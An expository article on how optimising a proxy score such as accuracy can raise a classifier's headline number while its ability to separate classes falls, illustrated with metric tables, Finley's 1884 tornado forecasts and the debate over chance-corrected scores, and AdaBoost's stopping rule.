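# Optimising a proxy score: how a classifier's headline number can rise while it separates the classes less well

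## How a classifier's score can rise while it separates the classes less well

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, scans into diseased and healthy, or borrowers into those who will default and those who will repay. Most classifiers today are statistical models that a computer fits to examples with known answers. When there are two classes, the one people are looking for (the spam, the disease, the default) is by convention called positive and the other negative. A classifier should separate positives from negatives, and how well it does this is called discrimination.

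Developers need a number to train, tune and compare models, and they usually choose one that is easy to compute. The most common is accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is then a proxy score, a number that people optimise in place of the quality they want. Optimisation selects whatever raises the score. Separating the classes better raises accuracy, but when positives are rare, it is easier to raise it by labelling more cases negative. If one case in a hundred is positive, a rule that labels every case negative is 99% accurate but detects no positives. This is called the accuracy paradox. John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but never forecasting a tornado would have been correct more often. Raising a proxy score without improving the quality wanted is called gaming, whether or not anyone intends it.

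Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the strong form in machine learning as a fall in the expected true quality of the models that pass a threshold on the proxy as that threshold rises. These failures can happen without anyone trying to game the proxy. Of the four kinds of Goodhart failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed, summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is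 a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), only one involves an adversary who does so.

A proxy can enter at three points in the making of a classifier: training, setting the threshold, and selecting among finished models.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a penalty for errors on the training examples. The loss is nearly always a stand-in for the measure of interest, often because that measure would take too much computation to optimise directly. The method in *Scaling Up ROC-Optimizing Support Vector Machines* (2025) trains a classifier to maximise AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, instead of accuracy. Doing this exactly requires comparing every positive example with every negative one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. The paper introduces an approximation that makes the computation manageable.

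Most models give each case a score or a probability, and label the case positive if that value is above a threshold. Many people leave the threshold at a default of 0.5, while others tune it to maximise accuracy or some other headline number.

People often choose among models by a single number. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined the results of nearly 3,900 papers on Papers with Code, a public repository of benchmark results. Accuracy was the most common measure, used on 38% of the benchmark datasets. On 83.1% of those, no other kind of measure was reported. These figures describe practice up to mid-2020, when the data end.

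### The table of outcomes and the scores that come from it

Every decision of a two-class classifier falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Labelled negative | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

N is the total number of cases, and p = (TP + FN)/N is the share that are truly positive, called the base rate or prevalence. All the usual scores for decisions are functions of the four counts. The two right-hand columns of the next table give each score's value for a classifier that always returns the same answer and so carries no information.

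| Score | Formula | Always "negative" | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR; recall, sensitivity) | TP/(TP + FN) | 0 | 1 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP/(FP + TN) | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | undefined | p |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/N | 1 − p | p |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 2p/(1 + p) |
| Informedness (Youden's J, Peirce skill score) | TPR − FPR | 0 | 0 |
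| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Markedness | TP/(TP + FP) − FN/(FN + TN) | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − e)/(1 − e) | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0 | 0 |

In the formula for kappa, e is the expected accuracy of random guessing that assigns positive labels at the same rate as the classifier. If that rate is b, then e = pb + (1 − p)(1 − b). When a classifier gives every case the same label, markedness and MCC are strictly zero divided by zero, and Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, sets them to 0 as the limiting value.

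Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two classes, with the base rate as the weight:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

When p, the proportion of positives, is small, accuracy gives nearly all the weight to the negatives. Balanced accuracy replaces the weights p and 1 − p with one half each, so it equals (informedness + 1)/2, which is informedness on a different scale.

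F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. It has a reputation as the sensible choice for rare positives, since it gives nothing to a classifier that never says "positive". Its weakness is that the count of true negatives does not appear in it anywhere; as Powers points out, that count can vary freely without changing the score. F1 also moves with the base rate. A classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 earns an F1 of 0.54 when a tenth of the cases are positive and 0.78 when half of them are, though it treats each class exactly as before. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) maps this over a range of base rates and finds AUC flat throughout, while F1 becomes easy to push up once positives are the majority. At that point always answering "positive" pays very well. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) has an example, a task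 of spotting sentences too complex for the simplified encyclopedia Vikidia. Most sentences are too complex, so a classifier that flags every one of them gets an F1 of about 0.93. Its AUC is 0.5, the value for no discrimination. (F1 causes a different sort of trouble when positives are rare, because of where it puts the best threshold.)

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, does not fix this problem. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a test of language models on calls to a helpline, one model answered "negative" to every call and got a macro-F1 of 41.18 out of 100 for detecting high risk. On a broader "at risk" category, three other models answered "positive" to almost every call and got between 33.63 and 37.22. A clinician would care a great deal whether a helpline's model missed every high-risk call or flagged almost every call, but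 the two failures get similar scores.

The scores with a zero in both right-hand columns are chance-corrected, which means that guessing without information earns 0. Informedness is the easiest of them to interpret. Suppose that a model knows the right answer in half the cases and in the other half guesses "positive" with probability g. Its TPR is then 0.5 + 0.5g and its FPR is 0.5g. Informedness is the difference between them, which is 0.5 for any g, the share of cases in which the model knew the answer. Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, simulated a model of this kind on GQA, a set of questions about images. On questions with two possible answers, its accuracy was about 75% and its informedness converged on 0.5. Kappa and MCC also correct for chance but respond differently to the base rate and to the rate of positive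 labels, so people still dispute which of the corrected scores to use.

### A worked example at a base rate of 10%

In a set of 1,000 cases, 100 are positive. Classifier A correctly flags 70 of the positives and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negatives. Classifier B correctly flags 20 positives and wrongly flags 9 negatives.

| | A | B | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
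| FPR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| Informedness | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.69 | undefined |
| Markedness | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0 |

B's accuracy is 3.1 points higher than A's, but its informedness is less than a third of A's. A finds most of the positives, yet it also has lower accuracy than a rule that labels every case negative and finds none. A developer who starts from A and accepts any change that raises accuracy could therefore end up with that rule and count it as a two-point improvement.

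In this example, F1, kappa and MCC rank the classifiers in the same order as informedness. Precision and markedness rank them in the same order as accuracy, because B's few positive labels are more often right. Some chance-corrected scores, such as markedness, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Whether B is the worse classifier depends on how bad each kind of error is. B makes 89 mistakes and A makes 120, so B is better for someone who minds a miss exactly as much as a false alarm. For that person, accuracy is the goal itself rather than a proxy. Moving from A to B adds 50 misses and removes 81 false alarms, so A is better if a miss is more than 81/50, or about 1.6, times as bad as a false alarm. In screening for disease or fraud, the ratio is usually far higher. Informedness also weights the two errors. At a base rate of 10%, it ranks classifiers exactly as a weighted error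 count would if one miss counted as much as nine false alarms. Powers handles unequal error costs in the same way, multiplying the ratio of negatives to positives by the cost ratio. The objection to accuracy, which is sometimes overstated, is therefore that it weights a miss and a false alarm equally, usually without anyone having decided that it should, and that when positives are rare, separating the classes then adds almost nothing to the score.

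### When accuracy and informedness part ways

The example generalises. Let a change to the classifier lower its TPR by x and its FPR by y, as happens when it becomes more reluctant to answer "positive". From the formula for accuracy as a weighted average,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × y − p × x,

change in informedness = y − x.

Accuracy rises if x is less than y(1 − p)/p. Informedness falls if x is greater than y. Both happen at once whenever

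y < x < y(1 − p)/p.

From A to B, x is 0.50 and y is 0.09. The factor (1 − p)/p is 9, so the upper limit on x is 9 × 0.09 = 0.81, and x is well within the range.

That factor is the number of negatives per positive, and it sets the width of the window. With classes of equal size it is 1 and the window closes, because accuracy and balanced accuracy are then equal. At a base rate of 20% it is 4. At 1% it is 99, and removing one percentage point of false alarms can outweigh a TPR loss of almost any size. When positives are the majority, the direction reverses, so accuracy rises and informedness falls as the classifier becomes too ready to predict "positive".

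The condition does not imply that optimisation must end up inside the window. A change that raises TPR and lowers FPR improves both scores, so a learner benefits from finding such changes. Gaming becomes likely when these changes run out or are hard to find (because the features are weak, for example, or there are too few positive examples), because the learner can always give the common answer more often without knowing anything about the cases.

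### A moved threshold and a worse ranking

A fall in informedness can come about in two quite different ways, and a headline score does not distinguish them.

Suppose first that only the threshold changes and the model's scores stay the same. Each threshold gives one point on a plot of TPR against FPR, and together these points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUC, equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for scores that carry no information. Changing the threshold moves the classifier along the curve without changing AUC. The ratio x/y from the last section is the slope of the line between two points on the curve, so accuracy and informedness move in opposite directions when that slope lies between 1 and (1 − p)/p.

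The best thresholds for accuracy and informedness can be far apart. If the model's probabilities are right, accuracy is highest with the threshold at 0.5. Informedness is highest with the threshold at the base rate, because labelling a case positive adds more to TPR than to FPR whenever its probability exceeds the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a patient with a 30% chance of disease is three times as likely as the average patient to have it, but a threshold of 0.5 still classifies that patient as healthy.

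Alternatively, the model may rank positives above negatives less reliably than before. The ROC curve then moves towards the diagonal, and AUC falls. A moved threshold is easy to move back, but no threshold can repair a worse ranking, so someone has to retrain or replace the model.

A and B could be the same model at two thresholds. Both points fit on a single ROC curve, and the area under it is 0.81 if straight lines join the points to each other and to the corners. But B could also be a separate and much poorer model with an AUC of about 0.60. Each classifier's four counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which is true.

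An experiment in *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is close to a pure case of moved decisions. The researchers trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about 18 diseases in CT scans, once on data with the natural ratio of about 4.2 negatives per positive and once on data rebalanced to equal numbers of each.

| Training data | Accuracy | TPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ratio | 83.75% | 30.38% | 79.69% |
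| Balanced | 71.65% | 71.92% | 79.04% |

The model trained on the natural ratio is 12 points more accurate but misses most cases of disease, and for four of the 18 diseases it never gave a positive answer. If both models faced the same mix of test cases, informedness is about 0.27 for this model and about 0.44 for the model trained on rebalanced data. AUC hardly differs between them, and the median change per disease was 51.2 points in TPR but 0.5 in AUC. This compares two training runs rather than two thresholds on one model, and Liu and colleagues note that rebalancing can alter the ranking, though in their data it mostly did not. They report AUC as their main measure and, where they need a yes or no, set the threshold where informedness is greatest.

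In one credit-scoring study, the ranking differs as well. Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, fitted four standard tree-based models to loans from Lending Club, a consumer lender, and left every threshold at its default. LightGBM had the highest accuracy, 0.875, but also the lowest AUC, 0.650. Its TPR for defaults was 0.0%, so its accuracy is essentially the share of borrowers who repaid. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy, 0.869, and the highest AUC, 0.718. The accuracy gap of 0.6 points is small, and the other two models do not follow an exact reverse order, but anyone choosing by accuracy would still have picked the model that ranks borrowers worst. On a second set of loans, from Home Credit, the AUCs ran from 0.638 to 0.739 and the accuracies only from 0.919 to 0.920, so accuracy was practically no guide to which model ranked borrowers better.

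Language models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners*, Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec (2025) fitted a language model to prediction tasks on linked database tables, some with only 1.5 to 5% positives. They usually saw "a very high accuracy but a pretty low AUC-ROC", though they gave no figures for it. To address this, they used focal loss, a training penalty that gives easy examples less weight.

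AUC ignores the decision threshold, so it cannot detect a bad one. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* describes a model that reached an AUC of 75.13 out of 100 but, in the study's judgement, made poor decisions, which are what a helpline acts on. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) reports a milder case from a comparison of methods for handling imbalance, in which one method led on balanced accuracy but all had similar AUCs. The paper cautions against preferring AUC automatically when classes are unequal. However, the methods may have differed mainly in their thresholds, in which case AUC correctly showed that their rankings were similar. Under either interpretation, distinguishing a moved threshold from a worse model requires one score for the ranking and another for the decisions.

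AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% probability turn out positive. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Proper scoring rules do take calibration into account. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower values are better. For a case whose true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is smallest at f = q. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper.

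Accuracy does not reward a forecaster for stating the true probability, since it treats a stated 5% and a stated 45% alike. Blagec and colleagues argue for proper scoring rules on the practical grounds that they separate estimating probabilities from choosing a threshold, and that the Brier score also splits into parts for discrimination and calibration. Clinical researchers rely on such rules when they check risk models. Readers still need the base rate to interpret the score. A forecaster who states 10% for every case at a base rate of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, and one who always states zero gets 0.10. Both scores look close to a perfect 0, but neither forecaster separates positives from negatives.

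## Tornado forecasts of 1884: 96.6% correct, and beaten by never forecasting a tornado

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, the branch that issued the country's weather forecasts, began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he used the morning and afternoon weather maps to state whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. In scoring the results, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of "tornado" and "unfavourable" as a forecast of "no tornado". A tornado forecast was right if, during those hours, observers saw a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly inside the district. His score was accuracy, the percentage of forecasts that were right.

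Finley published his percentages that July in the *American Meteorological Journal*, with almost no comment. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reprints the counts behind them. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy Finley would have had by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

| Period | Forecasts | Tornado forecasts | Of which right | Tornadoes missed | Finley's accuracy | Never forecasting a tornado |
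|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (8 hours) | 771 | 43 | 6 | 7 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April (8 hours) | 934 | 25 | 11 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May (8 hours) | 558 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May (16 hours) | 540 | 22 | 3 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Finley never added the periods together, but nearly everyone who has written about him since has done so:

| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
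|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley got 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts right, or 96.6%. Never forecasting a tornado would have got 2,752 right, or 98.2%. Switching to that constant forecast loses 28 hits but removes 72 false alarms, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. A set of tornado forecasts raises accuracy above the constant forecast's only if more than half of them come true, and 28% of Finley's did. The exception is the eight-hour block for May, where 8 out of 10 came true and he beat the constant forecast.

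In August a letter to *Science*, signed "G.", pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was the geologist G. K. Gilbert, though nobody has confirmed it. Gilbert made the same point under his own name in September and went on to propose a better score.

### The replies

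Gilbert thought that Finley's mistake was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, so he first left out the correct "no tornado" forecasts. That leaves 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast, seen or both, and Finley was right on 28 of them, a ratio of 0.228. Gilbert then allowed for hits that would come by luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random could expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, to come true. Finley's 28 is 15 times as many. Gilbert subtracted the 1.8 lucky hits from both the top and the bottom of his ratio and got 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. This changed the ratio little because so few hits were expected by luck. As Beh notes, Gilbert's 1.8 is the expected count that statisticians now use when they test whether the rows and columns of a table are related.

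The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible witness makes a share i of the forecasts, and that an ignorant one makes the rest, answering "tornado" at some fixed rate j whatever the weather. As with a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate gives i, the infallible share. For Finley,

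28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

In Peirce's model, informedness is the share of forecasts made by a witness who knows the answer. An ignorant witness makes the rest, 48% in Finley's case, and all the false alarms, so the probability j that this witness says "tornado" is 0.026/0.477, or about 0.055. Finley's table is therefore what one would expect from a forecaster who knew the answer 52% of the time and otherwise said "tornado" about once in 18 tries. Finley need not have worked like this, but the model gives his informedness a meaning that 96.6% accuracy lacks. Informedness, also called the Peirce score, also changes which of his periods looks best. The May eight-hour block has the highest accuracy, but its Peirce score is 0.57, compared with 0.77 for April, because he caught 8 of 14 tornadoes in those May forecasts and 11 of 14 in April.

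M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, wanted a score that depended on both the share of tornadoes that had been forecast and the share of tornado forecasts that had come true. He first multiplied the two shares, 28/51 × 28/100 = 0.154, and then removed the part due to chance from each, which lowered the product to 0.142. This is the Peirce score, 0.523, multiplied by the Clayton score, 0.271. The Clayton score swaps the roles of forecasts and weather in the Peirce score. It is the share of Finley's tornado forecasts that were followed by a tornado, 28.0%, minus the share of his "no tornado" forecasts that were, 0.9%. H. H. Clayton proposed it in 1927, and it is the same quantity as markedness. Doolittle's score is also the square of the Matthews correlation, which is 0.377 for Finley. Squaring loses the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would also score a perfect 1, as Doolittle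 himself noticed.

In 1888 Doolittle also tried correcting accuracy itself for chance. A random forecaster who issued 100 tornado forecasts would expect to get 2,655.6 of the 2,803 right, mostly easy cases with no tornado. Finley got 2,708 right, which is 52.4 more than chance. A perfect forecaster would get 147.4 more than chance, and 52.4/147.4 = 0.355. Meteorologists in the next century named this score after Heidke, who published it in 1926. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, describes it as a 36% improvement in accuracy over chance. That is easy to misread, since accuracy only rises from 94.7% to 96.6%. The number of errors falls by 36%, from the 147 expected by chance to Finley's 95. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for the score. He thought that averaging two such unlike kinds of forecast was worthless,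 and that taking out chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

| Score | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | proportion correct |
| Gilbert, uncorrected | 0.228 | 0 | threat score, critical success index, Jaccard coefficient |
| Gilbert, corrected | 0.216 | 0 | equitable threat score |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 | informedness, Youden's J, true skill statistic |
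| Clayton | 0.271 | 0 | markedness |
| Doolittle | 0.142 | 0 | squared Matthews correlation |
| Heidke | 0.355 | 0 | Cohen's kappa |

The zeros for Clayton and Doolittle are again limiting values. Accuracy is the only score in the table that ranks the constant forecast first. The table includes the other names because later researchers kept reinventing these measures. Murphy counts at least two rediscoveries each of Gilbert's uncorrected ratio and Peirce's score, and admits he didn't know Doolittle had preceded Heidke until he read the old papers.

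### Finley did have skill

Finley's forecasts did have some skill, and Gilbert said that they showed encouraging progress. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, puts the standard error of Finley's Peirce score at 0.069, so his score of 0.523 is more than seven standard errors above zero. The formula treats the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring districts on the same afternoon, but the true error would have to be several times larger for chance to be a plausible explanation. Some of the 72 false alarms may also have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. Finley wrote that his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts.

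His forecasts did worse the following year. According to Murphy, George Curtis scored those for June 1885 district by district and got 0.14 on Gilbert's corrected ratio, against 0.216 for the spring of 1884. That is still above zero. (Whether forecasts of this quality were of use to anyone is another matter, and Stephenson is careful to keep skill and usefulness apart.)

So a forecaster who had information about tornadoes had lower accuracy than one who had none. Stephenson shows that discarding tornado forecasts at random can also raise accuracy. He discards 49% of Finley's, much as if Finley had tossed a coin before each one and kept it only on heads. This leaves 51 tornado forecasts, the same as the number of tornadoes seen. Hits drop from 28 to 14 and false alarms from 72 to 37. Accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.4%, while the Peirce score halves, from 0.523 to 0.261. A coin toss contains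 no information about the weather, so the second set of forecasts can't be better than the first in any way a forecaster would care about. Accuracy rises only because each discarded forecast was more likely to be wrong than right.

### Farquhar's objection, and three requirements for a score

Any of the corrected scores would have shown that never forecasting a tornado involves no skill. But the scores for Finley's own forecasts range from 0.14 to 0.52, and his contemporaries were already arguing about which to believe.

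Henry Farquhar objected to Doolittle's product before Doolittle had published it. The Peirce score starts from the weather and measures how well the forecasts matched it, while the Clayton score starts from the forecasts and measures how well the weather bore them out. Farquhar accepted either score alone, but thought that multiplying them mixed two different questions. Doolittle was not persuaded, although he described the difference clearly himself. He wrote that a prophet who foresees every tornado would be perfect on Peirce's score, and a djinn who sends tornadoes to make the forecasts come true would be perfect on the other.

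Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, take Farquhar's side and build a general argument on it. They compare a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket disagree, the shopper's mistake is in the basket, but the detective's is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A forecaster is in the detective's position, because the forecasts have to match the weather and the weather is under no obligation to match the forecasts. From this and two further considerations they arrive at three requirements for a score of skill at forecasting rare and severe events:

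- It gives credit only for success beyond chance.
- It takes what happened as the standard and judges the forecasts against it.
- It counts a missed event as worse than a false alarm.

They argue that, of the scores in the forecasting literature, only Peirce's meets all three criteria. Accuracy, F1 and Gilbert's uncorrected ratio don't correct for chance, so the score for guessing varies from one table to the next. The Clayton score has the wrong direction of fit, and so does Doolittle's product, because it includes the Clayton score.

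Ebert and Milne have a subtler complaint about the Heidke score, which is that its conception of the best possible performance is incoherent. The Heidke and Peirce scores both have Finley's 52.4 correct forecasts beyond chance as the numerator, but their denominators differ. Heidke's is 147.4, which is all 2,803 forecasts minus the 2,655.6 that someone issuing 100 tornado forecasts would get right by chance. Nobody could issue 100 tornado forecasts and get all 2,803 forecasts right, because there were only 51 tornadoes and at least 49 of the 100 had to be wrong. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 tornado forecasts, and chance would then account for 2,702.9 correct forecasts, leaving 100.1 to skill. Dividing Finley's 52.4 by 100.1 gives 0.523, which is the Peirce score. Ebert and Milne don't object to reading the Heidke score simply as the proportion of chance errors avoided.

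The requirement about misses is less decisive than it looks, because Ebert and Milne support it with two invented sets of forecasts that don't describe the same weather. Each set has 511 forecasts and 5 hits. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, which makes 6 events, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses, which makes 10. Both sets have an accuracy of 98.8% and a Heidke score of 0.619, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second. Ebert and Milne conclude that the Heidke score puts no weight on the kind of error.

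A fairer test changes Finley's forecasts but keeps the weather fixed. If one of his hits becomes a miss, accuracy falls by 0.0004, the Heidke score by 0.011 and the Peirce score by 0.020. If instead one of his correct negatives becomes a false alarm, accuracy again falls by 0.0004, the Heidke score by 0.0026 and the Peirce score by 0.0004. A miss therefore lowers accuracy by the same amount as a false alarm, but lowers the Heidke score about 4 times as much and the Peirce score 54 times as much. Ebert and Milne concede that the Heidke score gives the right incentive when events are rare. Choosing between the two scores means deciding whether a miss should count about 4 times or 54 times as much as a false alarm.

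Nothing about tornado damage went into either. The 54 is just the number of negatives per positive, 2,752/51, which was 9 in the worked example at a base rate of 10%. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would be a drawback for severe events that are common. Stephenson also counts it as a weakness that false alarms barely affect the Peirce score when there are so many correct negatives. Doubling Finley's 72 false alarms would lower his score only from 0.523 to 0.497, so a forecaster has little reason not to over-warn. The argument from chance and direction of fit is a good reason to prefer Peirce's score as a measure of skill, but it doesn't show that the score weights errors correctly.

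### From judging forecasts to choosing them

In 1884 the scoring came after the forecasts, and Finley evidently wasn't trying to raise his percentage correct, since he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as observers reported them. Murphy found no sign that anyone in the dispute asked how a score might change what forecasters choose to forecast. The earliest mention of that problem he cites is from 1950, by Glenn Brier, who devised the Brier score.

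The problem becomes practical when people use the score to tune the forecasting method. Ebert and Milne reanalyse a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues of avalanche forecasts in Switzerland and Scotland. The method finds the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one, so k is a threshold. In the Swiss data, where the base rate was 7%, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. In the Scottish data, where the base rate was 20%, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. Accuracy keeps rising with k, then levels off, at 90% or more in Switzerland. At most 30% of the Swiss avalanche forecasts came true at any value of k, so each one was more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. Tuning the Swiss system for accuracy alone would therefore have meant setting k so high that it never forecast an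 avalanche.

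## Boosting: training an ensemble on accuracy or on a chance-corrected score

Tuning a threshold for accuracy changes a finished system, but a proxy can also do damage earlier, while developers are still deciding what the system should know. In the 1990s, developers of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical role of each word in a sentence, reported accuracies of 95% to over 99%. Entwisle and Powers (1998), in *The Present Use of Statistics in the Evaluation of NLP Parsers*, gave one of the best of these parsers, ENGCG, the sentence "I water the plants", and it returned noun, noun, determiner, noun. ENGCG starts with the roles its dictionary lists for each word and can only discard them, and the dictionary listed "water" as a noun but not as a verb.

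Entwisle and Powers guessed that about 99% of occurrences of "water" are nouns. A parser that also allows the verb will sometimes wrongly offer it for one of these nouns, so leaving the verb out almost certainly raises the parser's percentage on ordinary text. But the parser then can't handle an ordinary sentence that uses "water" as a verb. Entwisle and Powers did not suggest that anyone had pruned the dictionary to improve the figures. They also did not build the parser both ways and compare, so the rise in the percentage is inferred, not measured. They tested ENGCG on 14 short sentences of their own, most of which used a word in one of its rarer roles ("He fords streams"). ENGCG missed the role of the test word in 11 of them, and the Brill tagger, another well-known program, missed it in 12. A crude set of rules they had written in about an hour missed it in 10.

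The crude rules got 80.7% of the roles right on a passage of *Alice in Wonderland*, so Entwisle and Powers proposed counting 80.7% as zero. A parser that scored 97% on the same passage would then get (97 − 80.7)/(100 − 80.7), or about 84.5%. This is the same formula as kappa, with the crude rules in place of random guessing.

Fifteen years later, Powers (2013) asked in *Adabook & Multibook* whether a learning algorithm can also raise its accuracy while separating the classes less well, without a developer's help. He warned that it is possible to "make your learner dumber and worser but get higher accuracy". He tested this on boosting, which trains many simple classifiers one after another and combines their votes.

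### How AdaBoost works

The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It needs a weak learner, which is any training method whose classifiers reliably do a little better than chance. A common choice is the decision stump, a rule that asks one question about a case (is this hormone level above 2?) and gives one label for each answer. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, set out the simplest version, AdaBoost.M1. With N training cases it runs like this:

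1. Give every case the weight 1/N.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted cases. Its weighted accuracy, a, is the total weight of the cases it gets right.
3. If a is below one half, throw this classifier away and stop.
4. Multiply the weight of every case it got right by (1 − a)/a, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Each classifier's vote then has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its weighted accuracy, and the label with the largest total wins. A weighted accuracy of 0.8 gives a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39. An accuracy of 0.6 gives about 0.41, and 0.5 gives 0.

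Step 4 forces each new classifier to differ from the last. Suppose a is 0.8. The cases the classifier got right have a total weight of 0.8, and multiplying by 0.2/0.8 reduces this to 0.2, the same as the total weight of the cases it got wrong. The classifier's weighted accuracy is therefore exactly 0.5 on the new weights. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as pushing the classifier to the level of pure chance. Training the same stump again would gain nothing, so the weak learner has to find another rule that works on the cases the last one got wrong.

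Freund and Schapire proved that if a exceeds one half in every round, the share of training cases that the final vote misclassifies is at most exp(−2S), where S is the sum over all rounds of (a − ½)². A thousand classifiers, each with a weighted accuracy of 55%, would together misclassify fewer than 1% of the training cases. The bound doesn't cover new cases, on which the ensemble may do worse.

### When one half is the wrong mark for chance

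The stopping rule treats a weighted accuracy of one half as chance, which is correct when the two classes have equal total weight. If only 6% of the cases are positive, a weak learner that labels everything negative has an accuracy of 0.94 in the first round. It therefore passes the test easily and gets a vote of about 2.7, twice that of the 80% classifier above, although its labels give no information about any case.

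With two classes, AdaBoost partly repairs this by itself. The constant answer gets all the positives wrong, so step 4 raises their total weight to one half. In the next round the two classes count equally, and a constant answer is right exactly half the time. Powers acknowledges that the algorithm may rebalance the classes in this way, but complains that this wastes rounds. The repair may not last, because later rounds change the weights again and can give one class more weight than the other.

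The theory of boosting is consistent with this. *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2011) gives the requirement for two classes as accuracy above one half on every possible weighting of the training cases. A constant answer fails this requirement because it gets exactly one half when the classes have equal weight. But the algorithm checks only the weightings it produces, and when one class has most of the weight, accuracy above one half may not show any ability to separate the classes.

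The rule is also too strict when there are more than two classes. Random guessing among K equally common classes is right 1/K of the time, so a weak classifier can be useful even if it is right far less than half the time. A stump that splits on a single number can predict only two labels. If the task is to recognise 26 equally common letters, its accuracy can't exceed 2/26, or 7.7%, and AdaBoost.M1 stops in the first round. Freund and Schapire conceded in 1996 that the requirement was "quite strong" for more than two classes.

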